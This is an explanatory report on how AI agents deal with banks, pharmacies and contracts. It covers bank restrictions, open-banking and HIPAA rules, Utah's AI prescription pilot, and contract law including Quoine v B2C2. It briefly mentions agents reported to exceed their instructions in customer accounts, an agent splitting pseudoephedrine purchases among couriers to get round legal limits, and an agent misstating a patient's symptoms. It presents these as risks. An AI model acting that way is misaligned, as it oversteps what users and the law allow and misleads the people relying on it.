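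For now, software mostly reaches bank accounts through third-party data access. The user picks her bank in an app and approves the sharing on the bank's own page, much as in OAuth. A data company such as Plaid then receives an access token and passes the information to the app. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta's assistant, Muse, gets balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details through Plaid.

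If the user instead gives the agent her password, the agent's actions look to the bank like her own. Two industry leaders warned at a banking conference that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

### Reading, preparing and paying

What an agent can do with an account matters more than how it got access. Suppose a user has $900 in her account and a $140 electricity bill. An agent that can only read the account tells her she has enough to pay. An agent that can prepare payments fills in the company's details and the amount, and the bank asks her to approve the payment. An agent that can move money on its own pays the bill without asking her to approve it.

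Read access carries a privacy risk, since a year of transactions can reveal a user's doctors, her donations and where she spends her evenings. But a mistake by an agent with only this access loses her money only if she acts on it. If the agent also prepares payments, her approval protects her only if she reads what she is approving. A $140 payment will still appear as $140 on her screen if a forged bill has given the agent a criminal's account number. Participants in Yan's experiment approved most of the out-of-scope actions sent to them for approval, so an approval button is weak protection unless the bank also checks that the payee's name matches the account.

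The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers give AI assistants the middle level of authority. Since August 2026, customers have been able to use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyze portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades. Hong reports that customers had to approve the trades, and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

Letting an agent pay on its own is a bigger step for the bank. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that payment systems are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Banks rely on this when they reconcile accounts and look for fraud. AI agents are less predictable. A bank can limit the damage by enforcing a fixed list of payees and a monthly cap, whatever the agent decides.

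### The American right to data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, entitles consumers to electronic copies of their account information. The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issued a rule in October 2024.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's data-sharing rule would require banks to share balances, recent transactions, upcoming bills and other data for free with companies that the customer authorizes. A company could collect only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer requested, and it would have to renew the authorization every year. Banks sued immediately. In 2025 the Bureau, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule, and it asked the public who should count as a "representative" and whether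 banks could charge fees. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished the rewrite.

If "representative" covers only people and companies that owe the customer a duty of loyalty, an AI agent's provider that accepts no such duty might have no right to her data. Without an enforceable rule, the provider's access depends on what the bank and the data company agree to.

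Even the 2024 rule covers only information, so it would not require a bank to carry out an AI agent's payment order. But that information includes what a company needs to start a payment, such as account and routing numbers. An electricity company that has those numbers and the user's permission can already collect its bill from her account. The agent could therefore arrange a standing payment with the electricity company without the power to send money itself.

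### Licensed payment companies in Europe

European law goes further. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which Britain copied into its own law, a customer has the right to use a licensed payment initiation company. The company asks her bank to make a payment but never holds the money. For the electricity bill, the process works roughly like this:

1. The user tells the company whom to pay and how much.
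2. The company identifies itself to her bank and submits the order.
3. The bank asks her to prove who she is with at least two of the three authentication factors, such as a password and a fingerprint.
4. The bank links her approval to the exact amount and payee. If either changes, the approval no longer works.
5. The bank sends the money.

The third and fourth steps are part of strong customer authentication. They suit an agent that prepares payments but hinder one that is supposed to pay overnight. Banks may skip the check for some payments, including small payments, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to payees the user has marked as trusted. An electricity bill that changes every month would not count as a repeated payment, but the user could add the electricity company to her trusted list.

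As with other logins, the check proves less if an agent has the user's password and can read her text messages.

A European bank cannot require a licensed payment company to sign a contract before accessing a user's account, and it may block the company only for documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent access. An AI agent has no right of access of its own, so its provider would need a license or a licensed partner. These rules do not protect an unlicensed program that types in the user's password. In November 2025 EU legislators reached a deal on a regulation that would replace much of the payment services directive but keep its requirements for licensing and strong authentication.

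Britain also lets software move money alone in some cases. Its competition authority required the nine largest banks to support variable recurring payments for "sweeping", which means moving money between one person's own accounts. The user sets limits, such as a maximum per payment and per month, and proves her identity once. A licensed company can then move money within those limits without asking again. The arrangement works the same way whether a simple formula or an AI model chooses the amounts.

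UK Finance, the banks' trade body, told the Financial Conduct Authority that agentic AI combined with payments and shared bank data could create intermediaries that buy things and obtain financial products for consumers. Farley, who works for the payments software company BPC, cites this comment in *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation* to argue that banks should supply the controls.

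### What six banks asked for

On September 22, 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. It sets out five principles: transparency, security, protection of privacy and data, freedom of choice for consumers, and compatibility between platforms (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*).

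The banks want companies to disclose when an AI agent takes part in a transaction and to explain more about how agents make decisions. They object to agents that ask customers for card details and type them into websites, or that steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, as PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) explains. That record would be similar to a mandate, and a bank could use it to tell whether the customer changed their mind or the agent made a mistake.

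The banks wrote that consumers "are not sure whether they will be protected" if things go wrong. That is a fair worry, but the banks can settle part of it by telling customers what they will refund. Their influence over the rest may be limited. Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that financial technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead.

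The principles concern shopping, and by freedom of choice they mean the freedom to choose among AI shopping services. They don't commit a bank to giving those services access to its accounts. Bank of America signed the principles in September and described its limits on outside agents three weeks later.

### The October restrictions

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 and heavily promoted its financial features. JPMorgan Chase was the first big bank to respond. On October 13 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent", because doing so was too risky for clients and the bank. A spokesperson said that JPMorgan blocks outside agents it detects trying to log in with a customer's details, but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers such as Plaid.

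Dimon also warned that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news report. This warning is somewhat at odds with the ban, because JPMorgan would have less need to protect itself if customers bore every loss.

Bank of America gave liability as its main reason for restricting AI agents' access to accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the bank will keep its limits while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that an agent authorizes. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The bank is also working with providers to make sure customers can trace money that an agent has moved.

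Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its digital banking platforms. It says the policy protects customers' accounts and information. Customers can still give certain open banking providers read-only access.

Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, similarly said he was concerned about outside agents using clients' credentials beyond Schwab's control, rather than about AI itself. The company was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab plans to let outside AI models look up balances and investment research, but not transfer money, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to data and tools.

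At all four companies, an outside agent may still be able to read an account through an approved connection, but it is not allowed to move money. It can tell the user that her electricity bill is due, but she has to pay it herself or set up an automatic payment. As with the shops' blocks, a bank can enforce its ban only against agents it can detect.

The security case is plausible, though the public evidence for it is mixed. Hong mentions a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Criminals ran those agents, so the campaign is weak evidence about agents that customers choose. A more relevant Axios report described outside tools that reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks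 Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*. Darth Sahara mentions a serious flaw in Muse that became public in September.

Liability for payments by AI agents is uncertain. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, warns that these payments may expose new gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main federal law on electronic payments from consumer accounts. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identity codes for organizations, thinks existing law can assign responsibility but that reliable proof of what the customer delegated is missing. GLEIF has an interest in that answer, but better proof would help under any rule. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy with the AI company Sierra, partly so that agents can identify themselves and show a customer's permission. A bank that accepted the protocol would still have to decide who pays for a mistake.

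### Are the banks protecting cheap deposits?

A less flattering explanation is that agents threaten the banks' profits. Suppose the user keeps $8,000 in a checking account that pays the national average of 0.1 percent, or $8 a year. Some online accounts pay between 3.3 and 5 percent, which would earn her $264 to $400. Most people never get around to moving the money. An AI agent could move it automatically and keep looking for better rates.

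Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that this could drain the low-cost deposits that banks use to fund loans. By Sløk's figures, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, or 16 percent of their liabilities. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

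The multiplication is correct apart from rounding, since three percent of $1.6 trillion is $48 billion and three percent of about $1.57 trillion is $47 billion. Interest is a cost before tax, so if the earnings are net profit, the fair comparison is with the after-tax cost, which would be about $37 billion at the 21 percent federal rate.

The $47 billion estimate also assumes that every dollar starts earning 3 percent, so it is better read as a ceiling at that rate than as a forecast. Non-interest-bearing deposits include business accounts, and people need some cash on hand for rent and bills. If a quarter of the money earned 3 percent, the cost would be about $12 billion.

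The banks have a motive because a large sum is at stake, but that does not show that they acted on it. A bank would let agents read accounts but stop them from moving money whether it was worried about fraud or about losing deposits. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear of an AI-driven outflow completely exaggerated, because customers can already switch quickly to higher-paying products online. But a bank's chief executive has good reason to reassure investors, and with AI agents, customers would no longer have to do the switching themselves.

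Other evidence suggests that banks restrict agents at least partly to keep deposits. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into better-paying products. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. JPMorgan is building a cash sweep called Smart Cash, so it evidently accepts software moving customers' money when it owns the software. It can supervise its own program more closely than an outsider's, but it can also decide where the money may go.

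Banks have faced this kind of competition before. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* says they responded to money market funds by winning the right to offer market-rate accounts, and kept their direct relationship with customers. Schwab and other newcomers took investment customers from traditional firms after 1975. An agent that picks the customer's account could take over the bank's direct relationship with the customer. NatWest describes merchants who fear that agents will compare them only on price. A checking account that pays 0.1 percent would do badly in such a comparison.

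The banks' motives should be easier to judge from what they allow next than from Apollo's totals. Moving money to another account in the customer's own name, under a monthly cap, carries less risk of fraud than paying strangers, provided the bank verifies who owns the other account. British banks already support such transfers. If American banks come to trust outside agents to pay bills but still refuse to let them move savings to a competitor, security will be a poor explanation for the refusal.

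## Collecting medicines and managing prescriptions

Pharmacies are less strict than banks about people who act for others. A pharmacist can usually hand a filled prescription to the patient's brother without paperwork. The main American health privacy rules come from HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. They apply to pharmacies, doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient information for them, but not to the patient, her brother or, in most cases, the company that supplies her AI agent.

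Suppose a user takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, has a week of tablets left, and asks her AI agent to get more. There is little direct evidence of how pharmacies treat such agents, and much of it comes from companies that sell the software, so the rules written for human helpers are often the best guide.

### Requesting a refill

If the prescription has refills left, the pharmacy only has to fill it again. Many pharmacies take refill requests by phone or online from anyone who gives the prescription number and a few details about the patient, so software can make the request. KallyAI sells an agent that phones the pharmacy about a refill and sends back a transcript. The company also markets it to people who manage a relative's medicines "with permission", and leaves medical decisions to the patient and the professionals. Pine AI advertises an agent that calls doctors and pharmacies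 and follows up until the task is done. These companies' advertisements are poor evidence of how often pharmacists cooperate with the agents.

The pharmacy may also have software answering the phone. Lumistry (2026) announced an AI voice assistant for pharmacies in April. VOXO, which sells a similar product, reports that its agent has handled more than 1.9 million calls and 488,000 refill requests. Paubox, a vendor of e-mail security for health care, explains that HIPAA covers an AI agent that handles patient information on behalf of a pharmacy or its contractor. However, HIPAA usually does not cover the patient's own agent.

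The pharmacy also has to decide what to tell the caller. If the patient's brother phones, it may share information "directly relevant" to his part in her care, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It can tell him that her lisinopril is ready, but has no reason to mention her antidepressant. This rule, 45 CFR 164.510(b), covers relatives, close friends and any other person the patient identifies. HIPAA's definition of "person" includes companies but not software, so if an AI agent phones, the pharmacy would have to treat the call as coming either from the patient, using a tool, or from the agent's provider, as a company she has chosen to help her.

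An agent that calls a pharmacy as the patient could face a stricter legal check than one that calls as her helper. Under 45 CFR 164.514(h), a pharmacy must verify the identity and authority of anyone it doesn't know who asks for patient information, but this duty does not apply to disclosures under the rule for friends and other helpers. In practice, both calls may begin with a request for the patient's date of birth, which her agent already has.

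If no refills are left, a prescriber has to renew the prescription. Amazon's Health AI can prepare a renewal request and send it to a licensed clinician at One Medical, Amazon's chain of clinics, who decides whether to grant it. If the clinician renews the prescription, the patient can fill it at Amazon Pharmacy or elsewhere.

### Answering the medical questions

Before a prescription is renewed, someone may ask the patient whether the medicine still works, whether she has new symptoms, and what else she takes. An AI agent with access to her records might answer "no new symptoms" because they list none, even though she has felt dizzy for a week. Her mandate should let the agent give her name, date of birth and insurance details, but require it to refer questions about her health to her.

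In Utah, software also asks the questions and can approve the renewal. A state pilot program lets the AI company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 each. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside company, to a standard set by NIST.
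2. She photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name on it to her identity.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent dose or schedule. If it finds one, a physician takes over.
4. The AI asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
5. It either sends the renewal to her pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI system, or refers her to a physician.

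The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a doubtful renewal to one. Physicians review the first 250 cases before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterward. After that, the agreement requires a monthly review of 5 to 10 percent of cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the 250 and 1,000 counts apply separately to each group of medicines.

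*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, describes the safeguards as meaningful. The identity check is stronger than a date of birth given over the phone, but the medical check depends heavily on the patient's answers. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who said public materials don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. A patient who wrongly says her tests are up to date may get a renewal that her own doctor would have refused.

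The early results don't settle whether the system is safe. From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. The low rate could mean that the system is properly cautious, that patients give up, or that the technology often fails. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic reports that reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI.

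The Utah service replaces the prescriber's part of the errand, so it offers little evidence of how a pharmacy would treat an agent sent by the patient. The patient could also have her own agent type the answers, and an identity check at the start cannot show who typed them. Drug Topics (2026) points out that the service depends on the patient to start the request online. The service doesn't help someone who discovers at the pharmacy counter that her prescription has run out.

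### Paying the pharmacy

An AI agent can pay a $10 pharmacy charge with a saved card. HIPAA lets the pharmacy share the information a helper needs to pay, such as the amount due. But payment is weak evidence that the payer is allowed to collect the medicine, because a thief could also pay.

Under 45 CFR 164.522, a patient who pays for a medicine in full can ask the pharmacy not to tell her insurer about it, and the pharmacy must agree unless the law requires the disclosure. An agent that submits her insurance details automatically would override that choice. The mandate should therefore specify how the agent may pay as well as how much it may spend.

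### Who may collect the medicine

A patient can send "a family member, friend, or other person" to pick up a prescription, according to HHS's *Can I have another person pick up my prescription drugs* (2008). The department's guidance for pharmacists, *Can a patient have a friend or family member pick up* (2002), explains that a relative or friend who asks for a specific prescription "effectively verifies" involvement in the patient's care. The patient does not have to fill out paperwork or give the pharmacist that person's name in advance.

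This reasoning fits her brother better than a courier. He probably knows about the tablets because she told him. A courier hired by her AI agent knows only what the agent sent him, and he would know just as much if a thief's software had hired him. The guidance predates AI agents, and a careful pharmacist might now phone the patient before handing the bag to somebody she has never mentioned. The patient could save time by giving the pharmacy the courier's name before he arrives.

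The pharmacy's own delivery service avoids most of this problem, since the pharmacy picks the driver and can send the medicine to an address already on file. The pharmacy should still check with the patient if her agent changes the address just before delivery. The driver needs her name and address but not the name of the medicine, which the pharmacy can leave off the outside of the package.

HIPAA permits a pharmacist to give a patient's medicine to a courier but does not require it. According to Drug Topics, the pharmacist uses professional judgment, informed by common practice, to decide what serves the patient's interests. A pharmacist who doubts the courier's story can refuse, even if the courier gives the correct prescription number.

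### When the pharmacy must deal with a representative

A patient's personal representative has more rights than a friend who collects her tablets. Under HIPAA, a personal representative is someone with legal authority to make health-care decisions for the patient, often under a health-care power of attorney. A power of attorney that covers only finances is not enough. Under 45 CFR 164.502(g), the pharmacy must generally treat the representative as it would treat the patient, on matters within the representative's authority. For example, the representative can ask for the patient's prescription history, which the friend has no right to see.

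The pharmacy has to verify his identity and authority if it doesn't already know them. It may also refuse to treat him as her representative if it reasonably believes that he has abused her or might endanger her, and decides that dealing with him is not in her best interest.

A patient who wants someone to have her information but not make decisions for her can sign an authorization instead. On Walgreens' form, a personal representative who signs for the patient must describe his authority to act for her. The form warns that privacy regulations may no longer protect the information once the pharmacy has released it.

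An AI agent cannot be a personal representative, just as it cannot hold a power of attorney. If her brother is her representative, he can use an agent to track her refills and draft messages to the pharmacy. The pharmacy will still want to see his documents and, if the agent asks for her full history, may reasonably want to hear from him directly.

### Three medicines, three sets of checks

The medicine can matter more than the helper's authority. Lisinopril is an ordinary prescription medicine. Oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, is a controlled medicine, which the law restricts because people may misuse it. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that federal law lets people buy without a prescription, but it is also used to make illegal methamphetamine.

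| | Lisinopril | Oxycodone in Minnesota | Pseudoephedrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may collect or buy it | The patient, or someone the pharmacist reasonably believes is acting for her | The patient or another person | The buyer, in their own name |
| Identification | HIPAA requires none for a friend's pickup | Photo identification in some sales | Photo identification and a signature |
| What an AI agent can do | Request the refill, pay and arrange collection | Ask the prescriber for a new prescription and arrange for a person to collect it | Find a store that has it |
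| Main limit | Refills remaining | No refills under federal law | Daily and 30-day limits for each buyer |

Someone else can usually collect a patient's controlled medicine, but GoodRx, a prescription discount company, notes that many states require government identification. Minnesota's statute requires photo identification from the buyer, who need not be the patient. The pharmacy can skip the check if it knows the buyer or the patient, and the requirement applies only when no insurer pays any part of the price. A brother who collects his sister's oxycodone may therefore have no duty under this statute to show his license if her insurer pays part of the price, although the pharmacy's own policy may require it.

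The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 sets the rules for pseudoephedrine. The store must keep the product behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The buyer must show photo identification and sign a logbook, entering their name, address, and the date and time. A buyer can get at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, or 7.5 grams in 30 days by mail order. These limits count only the pseudoephedrine base, about 24.6 milligrams of a typical 30-milligram tablet, so the daily limit is 146 tablets. No logbook entry is needed for a single package of no more than 60 milligrams.

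When a man buys his sister a medicine that has a purchase limit, the checks apply to him, even if he can prove that she sent him. He signs the logbook, and the purchase counts toward his own limit. An AI agent could get around the limit by hiring several couriers to buy a box each, which the law is meant to prevent. A provider should block that instruction even when each purchase would be legal.

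### Sending health records to an AI company

An AI agent that tracks a patient's prescriptions needs information about them. Under 45 CFR 164.524, a patient has a right to copies of her health records, normally within 30 days. She can also direct a provider, in a signed written request, to send an electronic copy from its health records system to someone else. Under HHS guidance, a provider may not refuse to send records to her chosen app over doubts about the app's privacy practices. The provider is not responsible for what happens to the records afterward unless the app operates on the provider's behalf.

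OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 23, 2026) announced that American adults can connect their medical records to ChatGPT and ask it about medicines or test results. ChatGPT asks permission each time it wants to use the records, unless the user chooses "always allow". It makes further checks before passing health information to another connected service, and may ask the user to confirm. The announcement covers understanding and managing health information, but not ordering refills or medicines.

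Anthropic connects its AI model, Claude, to medical records through a company called HealthEx. According to HIT Consultant (2026), HealthEx verifies the user's identity with biometrics and government identification. Claude can then retrieve specific items, such as a medication list, without taking in the whole file. A HealthEx partner executive told Fortune (2026) that users choose what to share and can revoke access at any time. The identity check is good evidence that the right person connected the records, but it doesn't give Claude authority to order the user's medicine.

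HIPAA usually stops protecting the records once they reach companies like these. OpenAI stated in *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for an earlier version, that HIPAA does not apply to its consumer health product. The law firm Epstein Becker Green also notes that HIPAA typically doesn't cover apps sold directly to consumers. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told The Record that the loss of protection is "dangerous" and that only OpenAI's own promises bind the company.

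Geoghegan's second point is slightly overstated. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorized disclosures. Washington State's My Health My Data Act adds consent rules for health information that HIPAA does not cover. But these protections are patchier than HIPAA's, and much still depends on what the company promised. OpenAI promises not to use connected records to train its foundation models or target advertisements. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in her conversations stays there until she deletes those conversations.

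Amazon is in a different legal position because it owns the pharmacy and the clinics. It treats Amazon Pharmacy and One Medical as a single organization under HIPAA, and says Health AI runs in a HIPAA-compliant environment. The pharmacy chain CVS has its own AI platform, Health100, which was open only to CVS customers in July. CVS's chief executive told Axios that Health100 could later connect patients with competing pharmacies (*CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care*, 2026).

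A pharmacy's assistant can already identify the logged-in patient, and HIPAA covers the information the pharmacy holds. But the pharmacy controls the assistant and profits when the patient fills her prescription there. An independent agent might find the same tablets for less elsewhere, but HIPAA probably wouldn't protect the copy of her records that it uses. For a single refill, she can reduce that risk by giving the agent only the prescription number and the name of the medicine.

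### Proxy access in the United States and Britain

Many American hospitals and clinics offer proxy access, which gives a helper a separate login to a patient's online portal. Patients use these portals to read test results, send messages and request refills. An adult patient typically invites the helper through the portal or signs a form. Some portals offer only full access, while others let the patient limit the helper to certain functions.

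In England, patients can use the NHS App to access health services, including their family doctor's practice, known as a GP surgery. A patient can ask the surgery to let another person act for her. The surgery checks the helper's identity and confirms that the patient agrees. If she cannot decide for herself, the surgery considers whether the helper has legal authority, such as a health and welfare power of attorney, or whether access is in her best interests. It can let the helper order repeat prescriptions, book appointments or see some or all of her record. The helper logs in to their own account and switches to her profile.

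Permission limited to ordering repeat prescriptions is close to what an AI agent would need for the lisinopril errand, but both systems enroll only people. For now, the brother could get proxy access and have an AI agent remind him when to reorder. Giving the agent his login would defeat the purpose of proxy access, because the surgery could not tell which of them was placing the order.

Teenagers complicate proxy access because a parent's authority shrinks as a child grows up. Under HIPAA, a parent is usually a minor's personal representative. But when state law lets a teenager consent to treatment alone, as many states do for sexually transmitted infections, the parent generally isn't the representative for that treatment, and state law largely determines whether the parent may see the records. American patient portals often reduce what parents can see once a child is about 12 or 13. English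 GP surgeries usually review parents' access at around 11, consider the child's maturity after that, and normally need the young person's agreement from 16.

A parent's AI agent could reveal information that these limits are meant to keep private. If it reads the family e-mail to track prescriptions, it may find a pickup notice for a 16-year-old's contraceptives and add them to the parent's weekly list. The portal would have withheld that information, but it can't control a message the pharmacy sent to a shared address. A teenager who wants privacy should give the pharmacy their own phone number, and an agent that manages a family's medicines should leave teenagers out unless they agree to be included.

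## Signing contracts and accepting terms

An AI agent may have to click "I agree" to buy a ticket or open an account, and that click can count as a signature. American law will usually treat the resulting contract as the user's own, even if she never saw the terms. It is less clear which of those terms bind her.

### What a signature does

A signature identifies the signer, shows that she intends to be bound, and links her identity and intent to a particular text. An AI agent that clicks for her preserves the link to the text best, because it can save the exact terms and the time of the click, which few people do. The agent also identifies her if it uses her account or presents a credential that names her.

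The user's intent is harder to establish. She meant to buy a flight, but she may have had no intention about clause 14 of the airline's terms. People who sign paper contracts without reading them at least know there is a text and choose to take the risk. A user who is asleep while her agent books the flight may not know that the airline asked her to agree to anything.

NCCUSL's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". According to its official comments, clicking "I agree" can qualify, but a person may also use a secret key only to gain access, without intending to sign. By that reasoning, the cryptographic signature on an agent's web request does not by itself sign a contract.

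### Electronic agents in American law

Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 sets similar rules for interstate and foreign commerce. Both laws use the term "electronic agent", which UETA defines as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to messages without a human reviewing each step.

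UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. Under the E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable.

UETA attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was her act, and its comments count her software's acts as hers. In one example, a computer orders goods in its owner's name when stock falls to a set level, and the order is attributed to the owner. The seller can prove that the order is the owner's in any way, including by showing that a password or other security check worked. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads UETA as suggesting that consumer purchases by AI agents can be valid too.

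The act also gives individuals a limited right to undo their own mistakes. Suppose the user books a flight herself, types 11 tickets instead of 1, and the airline's software gives her no chance to correct the order. She can cancel the order if she promptly reports the error, takes reasonable steps to return the tickets, and has not benefited from them. The airline cannot remove this right in its terms, but the right does not apply if a confirmation screen gave her a chance to spot the mistake.

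If her AI agent orders the 11 tickets, this right does not apply. NCCUSL calls that a system error and generally leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake. There is an exception when two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. That party can get out of an order containing an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure. An airline that agreed to compare every order with the user's signed mandate, and then skipped the check, might lose the sale under this rule. But a court might decide that the rule covers mistakes in sending an order, not an agent's poor choice of ticket.

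### Can a 1999 law cover an AI agent?

UETA assumes a program that works only within preset instructions. Its comments explain that the intention to contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". That fits the stock-ordering computer, because its owner chose the stock level at which it reorders. But the user of an AI agent may write one sentence of instructions and let the software choose its own steps.

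The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act say that AI might one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The definition does not require fixed steps, and the intention needed to form a contract can come from using a machine as well as from programming it. A user is therefore unlikely to escape a purchase just because the software decided how to make it.

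Sending an agent to buy a flight suggests that a user accepts the usual conditions of a ticket, but it is weak evidence that she wants a subscription. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, a legal commentary, observes that assent is harder to locate when it is spread across settings, permissions and the agent's own actions. UETA does not settle which terms the user meant to accept, because it leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary contract law.

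### Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, shows how judges can handle a contract that no human saw before it was made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market supplied. B2C2 traded there with software designed almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software set its prices from other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. One ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

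1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices.
2. Normal orders dried up, and B2C2's software offered ether at its fallback price.
3. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
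4. The best price was B2C2's, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible, and Quoine argued that the trades were based on a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows about the mistake. A court can also set aside a contract if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

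B2C2 won its contract claim by a majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal. The court held that the programs had made binding contracts, although neither side knew about them at the time. Because both programs were deterministic and could only do what they were programmed to do, the majority considered the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. It considered the whole period from when he wrote the program until the trades took place.

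The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority accepted this. It also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2's own reaction, the next morning, was to e-mail Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades because nobody had yet relied on them.

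The majority's method is hard to apply to an AI agent. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin, so it made sense to ask him why. If an agent pays $6,400 for an economy seat, nobody at the company that trained its model chose that price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that each step of a deterministic program traces back to a programmer's decision, whereas some AI systems can respond differently to the same input. The trial judge in the Quoine case had expected the law to develop for AI that might have "a mind of its own".

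The majority's reasoning could be adapted to agents that run errands, because the majority also considers what "the person running the algorithm" learns before the contract, and that person could be the user. If she tells her agent to look for fares that airlines have mispriced by accident, a court could hold that against her when it buys a $5.40 ticket to Denver. If she gave no such instruction and the agent finds the fare while she is asleep, she knows nothing about the mistake, and the majority's approach might let her keep the ticket, though Mance's test probably would not.

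His test seems better for AI agents because it does not depend on what somebody foresaw long before the purchase. It helps only with obvious errors, such as a $540 ticket sold for $135,000, which is the same multiple as in the Singapore case. An airline has no reason to suspect a mistake when an agent buys a $640 ticket.

### The UNCITRAL model law and later proposals

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model laws on trade, adopted one on automated contracting, which it published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that do not always give the same output.

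Under the UNCITRAL model law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, identifying that person may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the flight home, that would usually be the user, although her provider may control more of the settings than she does. A surprising result is not enough to deny attribution. The model law does not cover any claim she may have against the provider.

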